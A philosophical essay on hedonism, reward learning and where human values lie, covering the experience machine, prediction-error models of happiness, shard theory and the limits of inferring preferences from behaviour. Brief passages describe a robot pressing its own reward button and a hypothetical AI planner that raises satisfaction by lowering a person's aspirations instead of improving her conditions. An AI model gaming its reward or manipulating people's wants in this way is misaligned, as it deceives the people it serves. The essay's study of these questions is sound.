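In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone who plugged in would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, feeling as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them.

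Yudkowsky had a similar exchange in real life. The futurist Greg Stock told him that pills would one day reproduce the joy of scientific discovery and be more fun than the real thing. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would make sure never to take them. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody enjoys it. He wouldn't, for example, value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures nobody saw.

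He also points out that people can value something for itself even if it always makes them happy. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing, it reduces his pain, but his main reason for taking it may be that he wants to finish the essay. To reduce all values to happiness, someone would have to show that happiness is the only result people care about.

Hedonists can reply that these refusals show what people want, which may not be what is best for them. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that a person could coherently expect to refuse the pill and still think they should take it. Another suspected that he wouldn't want to go back if somebody forced him into bliss.

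People may also refuse because they dislike any drastic change. Suppose you learned that such a machine had produced your present life, and that your life outside it would be unfamiliar. If contact with reality mattered more than anything else, you should leave at once, but many people would at least hesitate. Some would stay for the friends they had made inside rather than for pleasure, so their choice wouldn't support hedonism either.

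These cases suggest that people care about more than how they feel, but they don't show that people care about whatever pleasure evolved to track. In our ancestors, pleasure roughly tracked how many descendants they would have, and a scientist who turns down the discovery pill isn't thinking about how many she will have.

### How much pleasure can a life contain?

Most people who reject the experience machine still think pleasure is one of the good things in life. How much pleasure a future could contain depends on which part of a learning system pleasure is.

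If pleasure is the level of something, such as reward, a constant good state is enough to sustain it, and doubling the reward doubles the total pleasure. If pleasure is instead the rate of improvement, sustaining it requires continual improvement, and increasing it requires faster improvement.

If pleasure is prediction error, the total depends on what people expected. It has a simple form when the agent's estimates are fixed, so that it always makes the same estimate in the same situation. Call the estimate at the start V₀ and the estimates after each step V₁, V₂ and so on. With γ as the discount factor, the discounted errors are:

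First step: r₁ + γV₁ − V₀

Second step: γr₂ + γ²V₂ − γV₁

Third step: γ²r₃ + γ³V₃ − γ²V₂

The γV₁ in the first line cancels the −γV₁ in the second, and the γ²V₂ in the second cancels the −γ²V₂ in the third. This continues until the agent dies, when there is no return left to estimate. Only the rewards and the first estimate remain:

sum of errors = (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) − V₀ = actual return − return first expected

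In *Subjective functions*, the psychologist Samuel Gershman (2025) derives the same result for average errors. Suppose three people each have a life worth 10. The one who expected 6 has a total happiness of 4, the one who expected 10 has 0, and the one who expected 14 has −4.

Hopes and fears along the way don't change the sum of the prediction errors. Suppose a life has two steps, with rewards of 4 and 6 and no discounting, and the person initially expects a total of 6. If they expect 5 more after the first step, the errors are 4 + 5 − 6 = 3 and 6 − 5 = 1. If false good news makes them expect 20 more instead, the errors are 4 + 20 − 6 = 18 and 6 − 20 = −14. The errors add up to 4 in both cases.

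If the agent discounts future reward, this holds only for someone who discounts happiness at the same rate. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a false hope of 20 adds 18 when it arises and subtracts 20 when it collapses, which is a net loss of 2 for an onlooker who counts every moment of a life equally.

Learning changes the sum because the terms no longer cancel exactly once the agent revises its estimates. In the simplest case, the agent is always in the same situation and gets a reward of 1 at every step, so with γ at 0.9 its return is 10. If it starts with an estimate of 6 and never revises it, every error is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 6, or 0.4, and the discounted errors add up to 4. If it corrects its estimate by half of each error, the errors shrink from 0.4 to 0.38, then 0.361, and the discounted sum is about 2.8. If its first estimate is too high instead, learning reduces its disappointment by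 the same proportion.

The table gives the totals for this life. In the last column, pleasure is half reward and half prediction error, with fixed estimates.

| Return first expected | Reward | Error, fixed estimate | Error, with learning | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 2.8 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 14 | 10 | −4 | −2.8 | 3 |

If the future were twice as good and everyone knew it from the start, the middle row would read 20, 0, 0 and 10. The gambling experiments suggest that reported happiness reflects the reward minus only part of what people expected. If pleasure over a lifetime worked the same way, a better world would make people happier even after they had come to expect it, but by less than if they hadn't expected it.

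### Are low expectations the cheapest route to happiness?

If happiness is a prediction error, raising the value of a person's life by 4 units and lowering their expectations by 4 units have the same effect on their happiness. The first may require better medicine, housing and schools, while the second seems to require no resources.

Low expectations produce a net gain only if a person is born with them. Suppose someone expects 10 and then hears false bad news that cuts the estimate to 6. The news causes an error of −4. When life turns out as well as they originally expected, they get an error of +4, so they have gained nothing overall. Likewise, the airline passengers in the example from Rutledge and colleagues are frightened before they feel relieved, and the fright offsets the relief.

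It also has drawbacks that the calculation leaves out. In the examples so far, the person gets the same rewards whatever they believe, but a real pessimist, like the one Daswani and Leike describe, may never try the thing that would have made them happy. Gershman makes a related point about self-deception. An agent that learned slowly would keep being pleasantly surprised for longer, but it would also make worse choices and collect less reward. And if it could make everything rewarding, it would come to expect that and stop being surprised.

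Gershman thinks people and animals do pursue pleasant surprises. He cites evidence that people prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is smaller. People at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. On his theory, people who are too optimistic will be disappointed by the truth, so they should put off learning it. In one experiment, pigeons preferred an option that gave them food half the time to one that always did, but only if a coloured light signalled in advance whether food was coming.

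These findings have other explanations. People might avoid a test because they fear the result or see little use in knowing it. The theory predicts that an animal will avoid information if its estimate is too high and seek it if its estimate is too low, so the theory can explain either behaviour unless researchers measure the estimate separately. For the pigeons, Gershman infers from the delay between the light and the food that the estimate was too low.

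Even if people choose this way, they may not think it makes a good life. Few parents would teach their children to expect misery so that an ordinary childhood would come as a relief.

### Why is lasting bliss so hard to arrange?

People get bored with what they enjoy, and many find the idea of endless joy without variety unappealing. Endless misery is much easier to imagine. In *Hedonic asymmetries* (2020), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that this difference arises because mistakes in the reward signal do more damage in one direction than in the other.

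Suppose a designer gives an agent a hundred possible activities, several of them worth about 10 a day, and sets one reward wrongly. If a good activity gets −50, the agent does another good one instead and loses little. But if staring at a wall gets 50, the agent does that all day and achieves nothing. Because the agent seeks out the highest reward, one overestimate can ruin it even if such mistakes are rare.

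Ancestors who found an easy source of bliss and stayed with it would have left few descendants, so any trait that made them tire of it would have spread. Christiano suggests that boredom and a dislike of meaningless pleasures are traits of this kind. No similar selection pressure limited suffering, because animals don't seek it out. One commenter added that if severe and extreme pain both make an animal avoid fire, feeling only the milder one has no advantage.

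Christiano considers this good news overall. If bliss is hard to achieve because of safeguards that evolved in our ancestors, it may not be hard for every possible mind. The safeguards only had to be good enough to stop our ancestors, and people who understood them could find ways around them. He allows that evolution might have produced safeguards that no mind could escape, but he thinks this unlikely. He thinks very good worlds are difficult but not impossible to create.

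Several commenters doubted that the two kinds of mistake are so different. If there is only one good source of food and an animal wrongly finds it disgusting, the animal starves. Christiano's argument assumes that there are other ways to do well, so its strength depends on how often our ancestors had them. Another commenter pointed out that hedonic adaptation corrects mistakes in both directions, since it weakens bad feelings as well as good ones, so it doesn't explain well why misery should last longer than joy.

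Others noted that evolution has not eliminated some easy pleasures. People watch television alone at home, and the rich mostly spend their money on luxuries instead of having as many children as possible. A defender of the argument can answer that wealth and television are too recent for natural selection to have had much effect, but that answer makes the argument harder to test on modern life.

The difference between liking and wanting weakens Christiano's argument further. An animal gets stuck on a false reward because it wants to return to it. If the animal could enjoy something intensely without wanting to repeat it, it wouldn't get stuck, and natural selection wouldn't limit its pleasure for that reason. The argument may therefore explain the limits on craving better than the limits on pleasure.

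### Is bad stronger than good?

Christiano also accepts other explanations, including that the worst things that can quickly happen to an animal are much worse than the best things are good. *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* (Tomasik, 2015) reports a version of this idea from Carl Shulman. A single event, such as a predator's attack, can end an animal's chances of having offspring. The best single event gives it only a chance of one more pregnancy, or a rise in status that may attract mates later. Selection would therefore favour pains more intense than any pleasure.

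An optimist can conclude that future minds with a different origin from ours could feel pleasures as intense as the worst pains. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes this view but questions its premises, including whether gains and losses were unequal for our ancestors.

Psychologists often treat it as established that bad things affect people more than equally good ones. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias* (Corns, 2018) argues that they should abandon this principle because nobody has said clearly what it means. The review that researchers cite most often for it treats both slower and faster processing of bad information as evidence that bad information is stronger. It is also hard to match a good event with an equally bad one. A large loss affects people more than a small gain, but the difference in size can explain that.

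### Raising everything by the same amount

Christiano's safeguards work against pleasures that an animal can seek out, but a general lift in mood comes with every activity, so it gives the animal no reason to prefer one to another. There would have been little selection pressure against such a lift, though perhaps also little in favor of it. A better mood might have made our ancestors more careful to stay alive, since every extra day would have been worth more to them.

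The philosopher David Pearce proposes something similar in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995). He wants to use biotechnology to replace suffering with what he calls gradients of wellbeing. People would still feel better or worse depending on what happened, but even their worst moments would be pleasant.

Suppose a toothache now feels like −6, an ordinary afternoon like 1 and a wedding day like 9. Adding 15 to everything makes them 9, 16 and 24. The toothache is still 7 points worse than the ordinary afternoon, so the signal would be intact and people would have as much reason as before to see a dentist, even though nobody suffered.

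Whether this would help depends on what pleasure is. On the level view, everyone would be 15 points happier for life, but if pleasure is prediction error, people would stop feeling the extra 15 points as soon as they expected them. Pearce's proposal works only if pleasure depends at least partly on a baseline that surprises don't determine. The stable differences between cheerful and gloomy people suggest that it does.

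His plan also needs a fixed zero point, or his engineers might change the numbers without making anyone feel better. Tomasik imagines an agent whose rewards run from 0 to 1. A reward of 0.7 is pleasure if 0.5 is neutral, but suffering if 1 is neutral.

### The woman who felt almost no pain

Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, may be the closest real example of a person with a raised baseline. At 66 she had a hand operation that usually causes a lot of pain, and afterwards she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reports two variations in her DNA, one common and one very rare. Together they seemed to weaken an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a chemical in the body that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. She had 70% more anandamide in her blood than the comparison group.

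Cameron's mood was unusual too. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and she said she never panicked, even during a recent road accident. Habib and colleagues describe her as talkative, happy and optimistic.

If she has been like this all her life, pleasant surprises can't explain her good mood, since she must have known for decades what her days were like. Her case fits the idea that people have a baseline mood that doesn't fade as they come to expect it. It also suggests that someone can be in a good mood nearly all the time and still work and raise a family.

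However, the researchers did not measure how much pleasure she felt. The questionnaires measure signs of anxiety and depression, so a person in an ordinary good mood and a person in an extraordinary one could both score zero. It is also not certain that her DNA explains her mood. Her son has the rare feature and feels less pain than most people, but the report doesn't describe his mood. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that this feature reduces the activity of the gene for the enzyme. But drugs that block the enzyme have done poorly in trials, so lowering its activity in adults may not be enough to reproduce her condition.

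Cameron also differs from the people Pearce imagines because she lacks part of the signal. She often noticed a burn only when she smelled her flesh burning, and she felt no pain from a severely worn hip. James Cox, a geneticist who worked on the case, has called her condition dangerous for this reason, according to Business Insider's *A 71-year-old woman who described childbirth as ‘a tickle’*. With Pearce's gradients, a burned hand would feel less good than an unhurt one, and she would pull it away. She is also forgetful and often loses words mid-sentence. It may be possible to have her good mood without these problems, but her case can't show that.

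### Futures that don't aim for the most pleasure

Yudkowsky is more interested in what people would do with a very long future than in raising everyone's mood. In his essays on "fun theory", he argues that a good future would offer novelty and real challenges, let people shape their own lives, and keep getting better. Christiano treats boredom as an evolved safeguard that wiser people might get around, while Yudkowsky thinks a life without novelty would lack something even if nobody minded. One of Christiano's commenters countered that joy without variety is just as good, and that most people have never had enough of it to find out.

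A life that has to keep improving may eventually reach a limit. If people need each year to be 1% better than the year before to stay happy, then after 1,000 years life has to be about 21,000 times as good as it was at the start. If they need only a fixed improvement each year, equal to 1% of the starting level, it has to be 11 times as good. For anyone who expected to live that long, it would matter a great deal which of these is closer to the truth.

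In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which machines can do all useful work and people can change their own minds at will. They could switch off boredom and enjoy anything they chose, so pleasure would be one of the easiest goods to get. Bostrom asks what else would be worth having. He distinguishes whether a person feels fascinated by an activity, as someone may be by counting blades of grass, from whether the activity is really interesting. People could also give themselves artificial purposes, as players do when they accept the rules of a game.

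According to tranquilism, which Lukas Gloor set out in a 2017 essay of that name, a moment is perfect if the person has no craving for it to be different, whether they are blissful or simply calm. On this view, the absence of pleasure is bad only for someone who feels a need for it. Unlike Epicurus, a tranquilist doesn't have to call this calm a pleasure.

Tranquilists can appeal to the way people think about other wants. Being able to make a stranger crave a product and then sell it to them is no reason to do it. Similarly, being able to keep a promise is no reason to make one. Creating a desire for pleasure and then satisfying it may be just as pointless.

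Critics answer that if a missing joy is no loss because nobody is there to want it, then by the same reasoning a missing agony is no gain, because nobody is there to be spared it. To treat the two differently, a tranquilist must also claim that unmet needs are bad while satisfied ones are merely not bad. That amounts to putting the zero point at the top of the scale, as in the version of Tomasik's agent for which 1 is neutral.

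Tranquilism fits oddly with the idea that happiness is prediction error. Accurate expectations bring the average error to zero, and a tranquilist might be content with that if it meant freedom from craving. But a person in constant pain can predict the pain exactly and still crave relief.

Tomasik mainly worries that a future with far more pleasure might also contain more suffering. He imagines a button that creates three minds, one in torture and two in equally intense bliss. He finds it obvious that nobody should press it. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that people who reason like this substitute their own tastes for those of the people affected, who may consider the bliss worth the pain.

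Tomasik replies that it is unclear whose judgement to use. Someone in agony may be willing to give up all future pleasure to make it stop, and someone in extreme bliss may accept any amount of later suffering to make it continue. He sides with the person in agony, but he doesn't think there is an impartial way to settle the matter.

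## If reward trains what we want, where are our values?

Someone in agony and someone in bliss can disagree about what their feelings are worth, and one person can be similarly divided on an ordinary day. Reward trains people's wants over many years, but different parts of the mind sometimes favour different things. To know what a person values, we first have to decide which part's preferences count as that person's values.

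One candidate for where our values lie is the inborn reward circuitry, which responds to things like sugar and warmth without learning. Another is the set of estimates people learn from experience, which guide choice by making some plans attractive and others repellent. The last is the goals a person endorses on reflection, such as being a good father or finishing a book.

### A drug she has never tried

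Nadia is a nurse who has never taken heroin. She has heard patients describe it, and she expects she would love it. When a friend offers her some, she refuses.

Heroin would probably activate Nadia's reward circuitry more strongly than anything in her present life. If her values are in that circuitry, she is refusing what she values most when she refuses heroin. Her learned estimates count against the drug, because the thought of the needle repels her and so does the memory of a patient who lost his home. When she reflects, she also has a reason to refuse it, because she wants to see her daughter grow up.

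Her refusal could still be a good way to collect reward. Suppose her ordinary life gives her a reward of 5 a day and her daily discount factor is 0.99. Her return is then 500. If heroin gives her 100 on the first day and 1 a day after that, her return is 100 + 99, or 199, so someone who cared only about reward would refuse it too.

Suppose instead that the drug is harmless, legal and free for life. It would give Nadia a reward of 20 a day, a return of 2,000, but she would stop caring about her daughter and everything else. Many people would still refuse it, just as many refuse Nozick's experience machine. The table shows what each candidate implies about the drug before and after she tries it.

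| Where values might be | Before the first dose | After the first dose |
|---|---|---|
| Inborn reward circuitry | Would respond strongly to the drug | Responds strongly to the drug |
| Learned estimates | Against taking it | In favour of taking it again |
| Goals endorsed on reflection | Against taking it | Perhaps still against, but these may change too |

### Does reward become the goal?

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes a learner without becoming its goal. When a reward arrives, the learning process strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens habits like spotting rubbish and picking it up, but it doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button unless the robot was already acting on them.

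The robot may later work out that it could press the button itself. But this would train it to keep pressing the button and neglect the rubbish. If it has come to care about clearing rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks the same reason usually keeps people from wireheading, which means triggering a reward signal directly, without the events that normally cause it. Nadia cares about her daughter, and the drug would turn her into someone who doesn't.

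Proofs show that certain learning algorithms eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that these proofs assume far more exploration than any real creature could survive. A person exploring that thoroughly would have to try heroin and jump off a cliff. He also points out that selecting for something doesn't guarantee a creature that wants it, since evolution selected for leaving descendants without making that everyone's main goal.

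However, Turner made his original argument about fairly simple learners, which don't plan by predicting future rewards. People can plan this way. If Nadia chose whichever plan had the highest predicted reward, reward would be her goal, and she would take the harmless drug. Turner has also accepted that a learner is more likely to end up seeking reward if it already understands reward when its training begins, as a language model does. Young children don't know about their reward circuitry, but adults know what pleasure is and can make plans to get it.

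Turner concedes that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. So pleasure is at least one thing people want. His argument makes it plausible that people end up with other goals too, but we can't tell from it how much weight those goals have.

Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into a theory of human values called shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. This activates a person's reward circuitry, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet up or tell a joke. Over time, this produces a "friendship shard", an influence on the person's decisions that becomes active in situations involving friends. According to the theory, a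 person's values are all of these influences together.

On this view, Nadia refuses heroin because she has shards that favour looking after her daughter and doing her job well, and heroin threatens both. She has no shard that favours heroin to compete with them, but a few doses would produce one.

That makes the new shard one of her values in the same sense as her love for her daughter, since reward produced both. Shard theory can predict which one will guide what she does, but Nadia may also want to know which one should. Pope and Turner could answer that her shards determine this too, by pulling her towards one plan or another as she thinks it over. If so, her conclusion may depend on which shards happen to be active at the time, and she might reach a different one in a hospital than at a party.

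### Expecting to enjoy something without wanting it

Nadia's belief that she would love heroin doesn't make her want it. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, argues that this is because the brain judges a plan using the estimates it has learned so far, and a reward changes those estimates only after it arrives. People can therefore understand exactly how a drug works without getting hooked on it.

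Suppose Nadia's estimate for taking heroin is −4 (the numbers here are invented). If she took it and got a reward of 50, the error would be 50 − (−4) = 54. Correcting the estimate by half the error would raise it to 23, and taking heroin would seem very attractive the next time. But when her friend offers it to her, the estimate is still −4, so she refuses.

Byrnes agrees that wireheading would be hard to give up once somebody had tried it, but argues that a learner doesn't have to be drawn to it beforehand. This also explains why a person might judge the harmless drug a disaster without being wrong about how it would feel. They are judging the future by what they care about now.

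Estimates must sometimes change before a person has tried that exact thing. Someone who enjoyed morphine in hospital may already find the idea of heroin tempting, and people queue for food they have only seen in photographs. The animals that went straight for salt water when they first ran short of salt are even harder to explain by past experience, because salt had never given them any pleasure. Byrnes can say that estimates carry over from similar experiences and that bodily needs can change them directly. His explanation then covers more cases, but it gives less reason to expect Nadia to keep refusing if she imagines the drug vividly enough.

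A more serious problem is that learned estimates can guide people's choices without representing their values. A man who is terrified of flying may stay at home although he badly wants to visit his sister. His very low estimate for boarding the plane determines what he does, but he would be glad to lose it. Nadia's estimate plays the same role in her choices whether it is −4, as it was before her first dose, or 23, as it was afterwards. If we think the earlier estimate is closer to her values, we must be using some other standard.

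### Can people be wrong about their own values?

People often say that they thought they wanted something until they tried it, as if they had got a fact about their own values wrong. In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) take this seriously and propose that people have beliefs about their own values, and that the brain treats reward as evidence for or against those beliefs.

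Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. Someone tries it, enjoys the taste, and concludes that it is good. Then they learn that they are eating ant larvae, feel disgusted, and lower their opinion. Next they hear that it is very healthy. This produces no particular feeling, but they already value health, so their opinion goes up. Finally, they realize that any insect in their mouth would disgust them, however good it was, so they partly disregard the disgust.

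The last step is ordinary reasoning about evidence. Suppose the person starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that they value a food. If they feel disgust at 90% of foods they don't value and 10% of foods they do, then disgust reduces that chance to 10%. But suppose with insects they feel disgust 99% of the time if they don't value the food and 90% if they do. Disgust then reduces the chance only to about 48%, because they would probably feel it even if they valued the food.

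Nadia could reason about heroin in the same way. It acts directly on the brain, so it would feel wonderful whether or not it served anything she cared about. Even if she tried it and loved it, she would learn very little about her values. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes manufactured reward as misleading evidence, much like an optical illusion. He compares a reward signal to the image on the retina, which the brain uses to estimate how far away an object is. In his view, the mind is trying to estimate a "basic value" that never changes, although people's estimates of it do.

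Nadia can't check her values the way we can check an optical illusion with a ruler. If two lines look different but measure the same, everyone agrees to trust the ruler. Nadia can compare the pleasure of heroin with her other feelings and her goals, but someone who thinks pleasure is what matters could make the same comparison and conclude that her goals are the illusion.

Wentworth and Lorell address this in a later essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. Readers can have true or false beliefs about Harry Potter even though they can only learn about him from books and films. On their account, values are fictional in the same sense and people learn about them from reward, so someone can be wrong about their values even though the values don't describe a physical object. But an author can write another book in which Harry behaves differently, and readers may then disagree about whether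 they have learned more about him or whether he has changed.

One commenter on the original essay objected that when people stop wanting something, their values have changed, and they haven't discovered what those values were all along. A commenter on the Harry Potter essay suggested a test to distinguish the two cases. If a single set of values gives the simplest explanation of all the rewards a person has received, the person was learning about their values. If the simplest explanation needs one set for earlier rewards and another for later ones, their values changed.

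For example, a woman may have loved team sports at 10 and choir practice at 40. One value, doing things with other people, explains both, so her values may have stayed the same. But if Nadia became addicted to heroin and lost interest in her family, two sets of values would probably explain her rewards better than one. By this test her values would have changed, although Wentworth and Lorell's reasoning about disgust suggests that she should disregard the pleasure of heroin. The test is therefore useful only if we have already decided which rewards to count.

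*Human Values ≠ Goodness* (Wentworth, 2025) makes the difficulty more obvious by arguing that the "yumminess" people feel when they imagine something measures their values. An addict may feel the most yumminess when imagining heroin. Another commenter on the Harry Potter essay goes further and thinks the brain uses reward only to find more reward. On this view, our talk about values is a story the brain produces because it helps us do things like cooperate with other people.

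### The hedonist's reply

A hedonist has a simpler explanation, which is that pleasure is the only thing worth having for its own sake and everything else Nadia cares about is a means to it. She values her job because it has given her pleasure, and her daughter because they are happy together. She refuses ordinary heroin because it would make her miserable in the end. If she also refuses the harmless version, the hedonist thinks she is making a mistake, perhaps because she can picture her daughter's distress much more clearly than decades of bliss.

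Hedonists can point out that people often treat means as ends. John Stuart Mill, a hedonist, observed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people first want money for what it buys and then come to want it for itself. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that the reward functions people write for machines, or that machines learn from people, likewise often mix what a person ultimately wants with the person's beliefs about how to get it. People can probably make the same mistake when they list their own goals.

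Learned estimates may add to the confusion. If getting money has often led to reward, getting more raises the estimated return, which can feel like good news even to someone who will never spend the money.

But something we first valued only as a means can come to matter for its own sake. A woman who took up chess to win prize money may come to love the game and keep playing after the prizes stop. The hedonist will say that she now plays for pleasure, and perhaps she does. That explanation is less plausible for a parent who pays into a trust fund that their child will receive only after the parent's death. The parent may feel good about it now, but if that feeling were the goal, a pill that made them falsely believe they had set up the fund would do just as well and cost much less.

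Hedonists can defend ethical hedonism instead, which doesn't depend on what people want. This avoids the trust fund problem but no longer explains what people value. On this view, human values are a poor guide to a good future, because they could be stable and still be wrong.

### An agent that chooses its own goals

All the positions so far treat a person's goals as a product of training or as something reward gives evidence about. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman asks how an agent could choose its own goals. His agent picks a goal, gets a reward of 1 for reaching it and nothing otherwise, and learns how to reach it. It picks the goal with the largest expected total of pleasant surprises, which is, as before, the actual return minus the return the agent currently estimates.

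Suppose an agent can make tea, learn to juggle, or try to fly by flapping its arms. In this invented example, making tea has a return of 10, and the agent already estimates it at 10, so the appeal is zero. Flying has a return and an estimate of zero, so its appeal is also zero. Juggling has a return of 8, but the agent is bad at it and estimates only 3, so the appeal is 5 and the agent learns to juggle. As it improves, its estimate rises to 8 and the appeal falls to zero, so it looks for something else to learn.

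This agent loses interest in each goal after mastering it. An observer who saw it juggling in March and riding a unicycle in June could not describe it as pursuing either skill, or any other single result in the world.

Gershman cites experiments in which people preferred tasks at which they were improving. In another study, an experimenter attached pencils to a wall and asked four- and five-year-olds to get one. Most took a pencil they could easily reach. When the experimenter suggested that they play a game to get the pencil, they tended to jump for a high one. Gershman's explanation is that jumping teaches children more about what they can do, but they may also enjoy jumping, even in ways they have already mastered.

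Gershman also uses the example of Bruce Masters, who set a world record by visiting 46,495 pubs, to show how determinedly people pursue goals they chose for no practical reason. But the example is awkward for his theory, because it is hard to see what Masters still had to learn after the first few thousand pubs.

Gershman also describes a less extreme agent, which subtracts only part of its estimate. If it subtracts 80%, the appeal of juggling starts at 8 − 0.8 × 3 = 5.6, and the appeal of tea is 10 − 0.8 × 10 = 2. Once the agent has mastered juggling, the appeal of juggling falls to 8 − 0.8 × 8 = 1.6, so the agent goes back to making tea. This seems closer to how people behave, since a person may spend a year learning something new and still want the same breakfast every day.

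Gershman acknowledges that the theory needs more work before anyone could build such an agent. One difficulty is that the agent has to predict its own pleasant surprises. If it knew that its estimate for juggling was 5 too low, it could raise the estimate, and juggling would lose its appeal. It would need some indirect clue, such as how quickly it had been improving.

Even if people do choose goals this way, they may still have fixed values. The agent's goals change, but the rule that selects them stays the same. Gershman notes that his agent can always be redescribed as having one unchanging task, if the description of its situation includes its internal state. That task is to find goals that it can reach and hasn't yet mastered. Similarly, someone who spends their life learning one skill after another might say that they have always valued learning.

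### Do changing feelings mean changing values?

Even if pleasure is always the difference between what a person has and what they are used to, their preferences can stay exactly the same. The argument that human values provide no fixed description of a good future therefore needs more than its starting claim that pleasure is relative.

Suppose living with close friends is worth 8 to someone, living alone 5 and living with hostile flatmates 1. If the person is used to 5, these feel like 3, 0 and −4. After several happy years with friends, they are used to 8, and the same arrangements feel like 0, −3 and −7. Every option now feels 3 points worse, but the order of the options and the gaps between them are the same, so the person would still say they want to live with friends.

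Adaptation can change how someone ranks their options if they get used to each one separately. Suppose pizza gives someone a pleasure of 8 and soup 6, and each pizza in a row takes 1 off the pleasure of the next. If they eat pizza on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, a fourth would give only 5, so they choose soup on Thursday. Few people would say that their values had changed. They like variety, and they would have agreed on Monday that they would want soup by Thursday.

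We can therefore treat many changes in what people want as the effects of one fixed preference that takes their history into account. But we could do this for any change. For example, Nadia's preferences could follow the rule "no heroin before the first dose, as much as possible afterwards". That rule never changes, but it would be absurd to say that her values stayed the same when she became addicted. If any possible series of choices counts as evidence of fixed values, we learn nothing about values by calling them fixed.

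A better test is whether the person would approve of the change in advance. The pizza eater foresees wanting soup and doesn't mind, whereas Nadia foresees wanting heroin and strongly objects. Gershman gives becoming a parent as an example of a radical change in what a person finds rewarding. Some people look forward to caring about things that bore them now, while others dread it and are glad afterwards. For those who dread it, it isn't obvious that their earlier judgement should count for more than their later one. We have to decide how to treat such cases if we hope to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer.

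Deciding which judgement counts would be just as hard if parenthood brought a steady pleasure, so the difficulty doesn't come from pleasure being relative. Relative pleasure would mean unfixed values only if a person's values were whatever gives them pleasure at the moment. Nadia's refusal is a reason to doubt that, and so is the fact that people keep promises that have become a nuisance.

### What behaviour can't reveal

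Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that we can't work out people's values from their behaviour alone. They treat behaviour as the product of a person's values and a "planner". The planner turns those values into actions and may do it badly, and an observer sees only the actions.

Suppose Nadia has become addicted to heroin. She takes it every day and keeps saying she wants to stop. Most of us would say she values stopping and can't manage it, but at least three other explanations fit everything she does.

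- She is a perfect planner, and she values taking heroin while saying that she wants to stop.
- She is a perfectly bad planner, who values the opposite of everything she does and fails every time.
- She has no values, and her planner produces her behaviour as a set of reflexes.

An observer could watch her for the rest of her life without ruling any of these out, because they all predict the same behaviour in every situation.

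Armstrong and Mindermann show that picking the simplest of the explanations that fit the data equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose someone has written down the correct explanation, with all of Nadia's values and weaknesses. That is enough to calculate what she would do in any situation. Adding one short line, "whatever she does is what she values", turns it into the perfect-planner explanation. So the simplest perfect-planner explanation is at most slightly longer than the correct one. It may well be shorter, because it doesn't have to separate her values from her weaknesses.

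The result shows that an observer has to make some assumptions about how people's actions relate to their values, not that people lack values or that their values change. We routinely assume that a chess player who loses was trying to win, and that someone who apologises for shouting thinks it was a mistake. These assumptions are usually sensible, but observing more behaviour would not prove them.

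Brain scans would provide more evidence, but we would still need assumptions to interpret it. A complete map of Nadia's brain might show her reward circuitry responding to heroin, her learned estimates drawing her towards it, and her goals conflicting with using it. Someone would have to decide which of these to count as her values.

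## Can a good future be specified if what people want keeps changing?

Even if we agreed on which part of a person's mind holds their values, those values might be different in ten years, and whoever was planning the person's future might be able to change them.

A toy model shows why this matters:

satisfaction = conditions − aspiration

Marta's conditions are at 5 and she aspires to 8, so her satisfaction is 5 − 8 = −3. A planner, such as a government or an AI system, could improve her damp flat and dull job until her conditions reached 8, which would raise her satisfaction to 0. Or it could leave the flat and job alone and persuade her to aspire to only 4, which would raise her satisfaction to +1. A planner that maximises satisfaction, and can do only one of these things, will lower her aspirations instead of improving her conditions.

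The planner has less reason to lower Marta's aspiration if satisfaction depends partly on conditions themselves, as the gambling experiments suggest for momentary happiness. Suppose satisfaction is half conditions and half the gap between conditions and aspiration, which works out to conditions minus half of aspiration. With conditions at 5 and an aspiration of 8, Marta starts at 5 − 4 = 1. Raising her conditions to 8 gives 8 − 4 = 4, while lowering her aspiration to 4 gives 5 − 2 = 3, so the planner repairs the flat. But if it could persuade her to aspire to 0, her satisfaction would be 5, and it would leave the flat damp.

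The planner goes wrong because it scores each plan against the aspiration Marta would have under that plan. If it used the same aspiration for both plans, whether 8 or 4, the better flat would score higher, because subtracting the same number from every option doesn't change their order, as in the earlier choice of flatmates. Cases are harder when a person's earlier and later selves would rank the options differently.

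Lowering someone's aspirations isn't always wrong, either. A perfectionist may pay a therapist to help her expect less of herself, and feel much better for it. Unlike Marta, she asked for the change.

### People who have learned to want less

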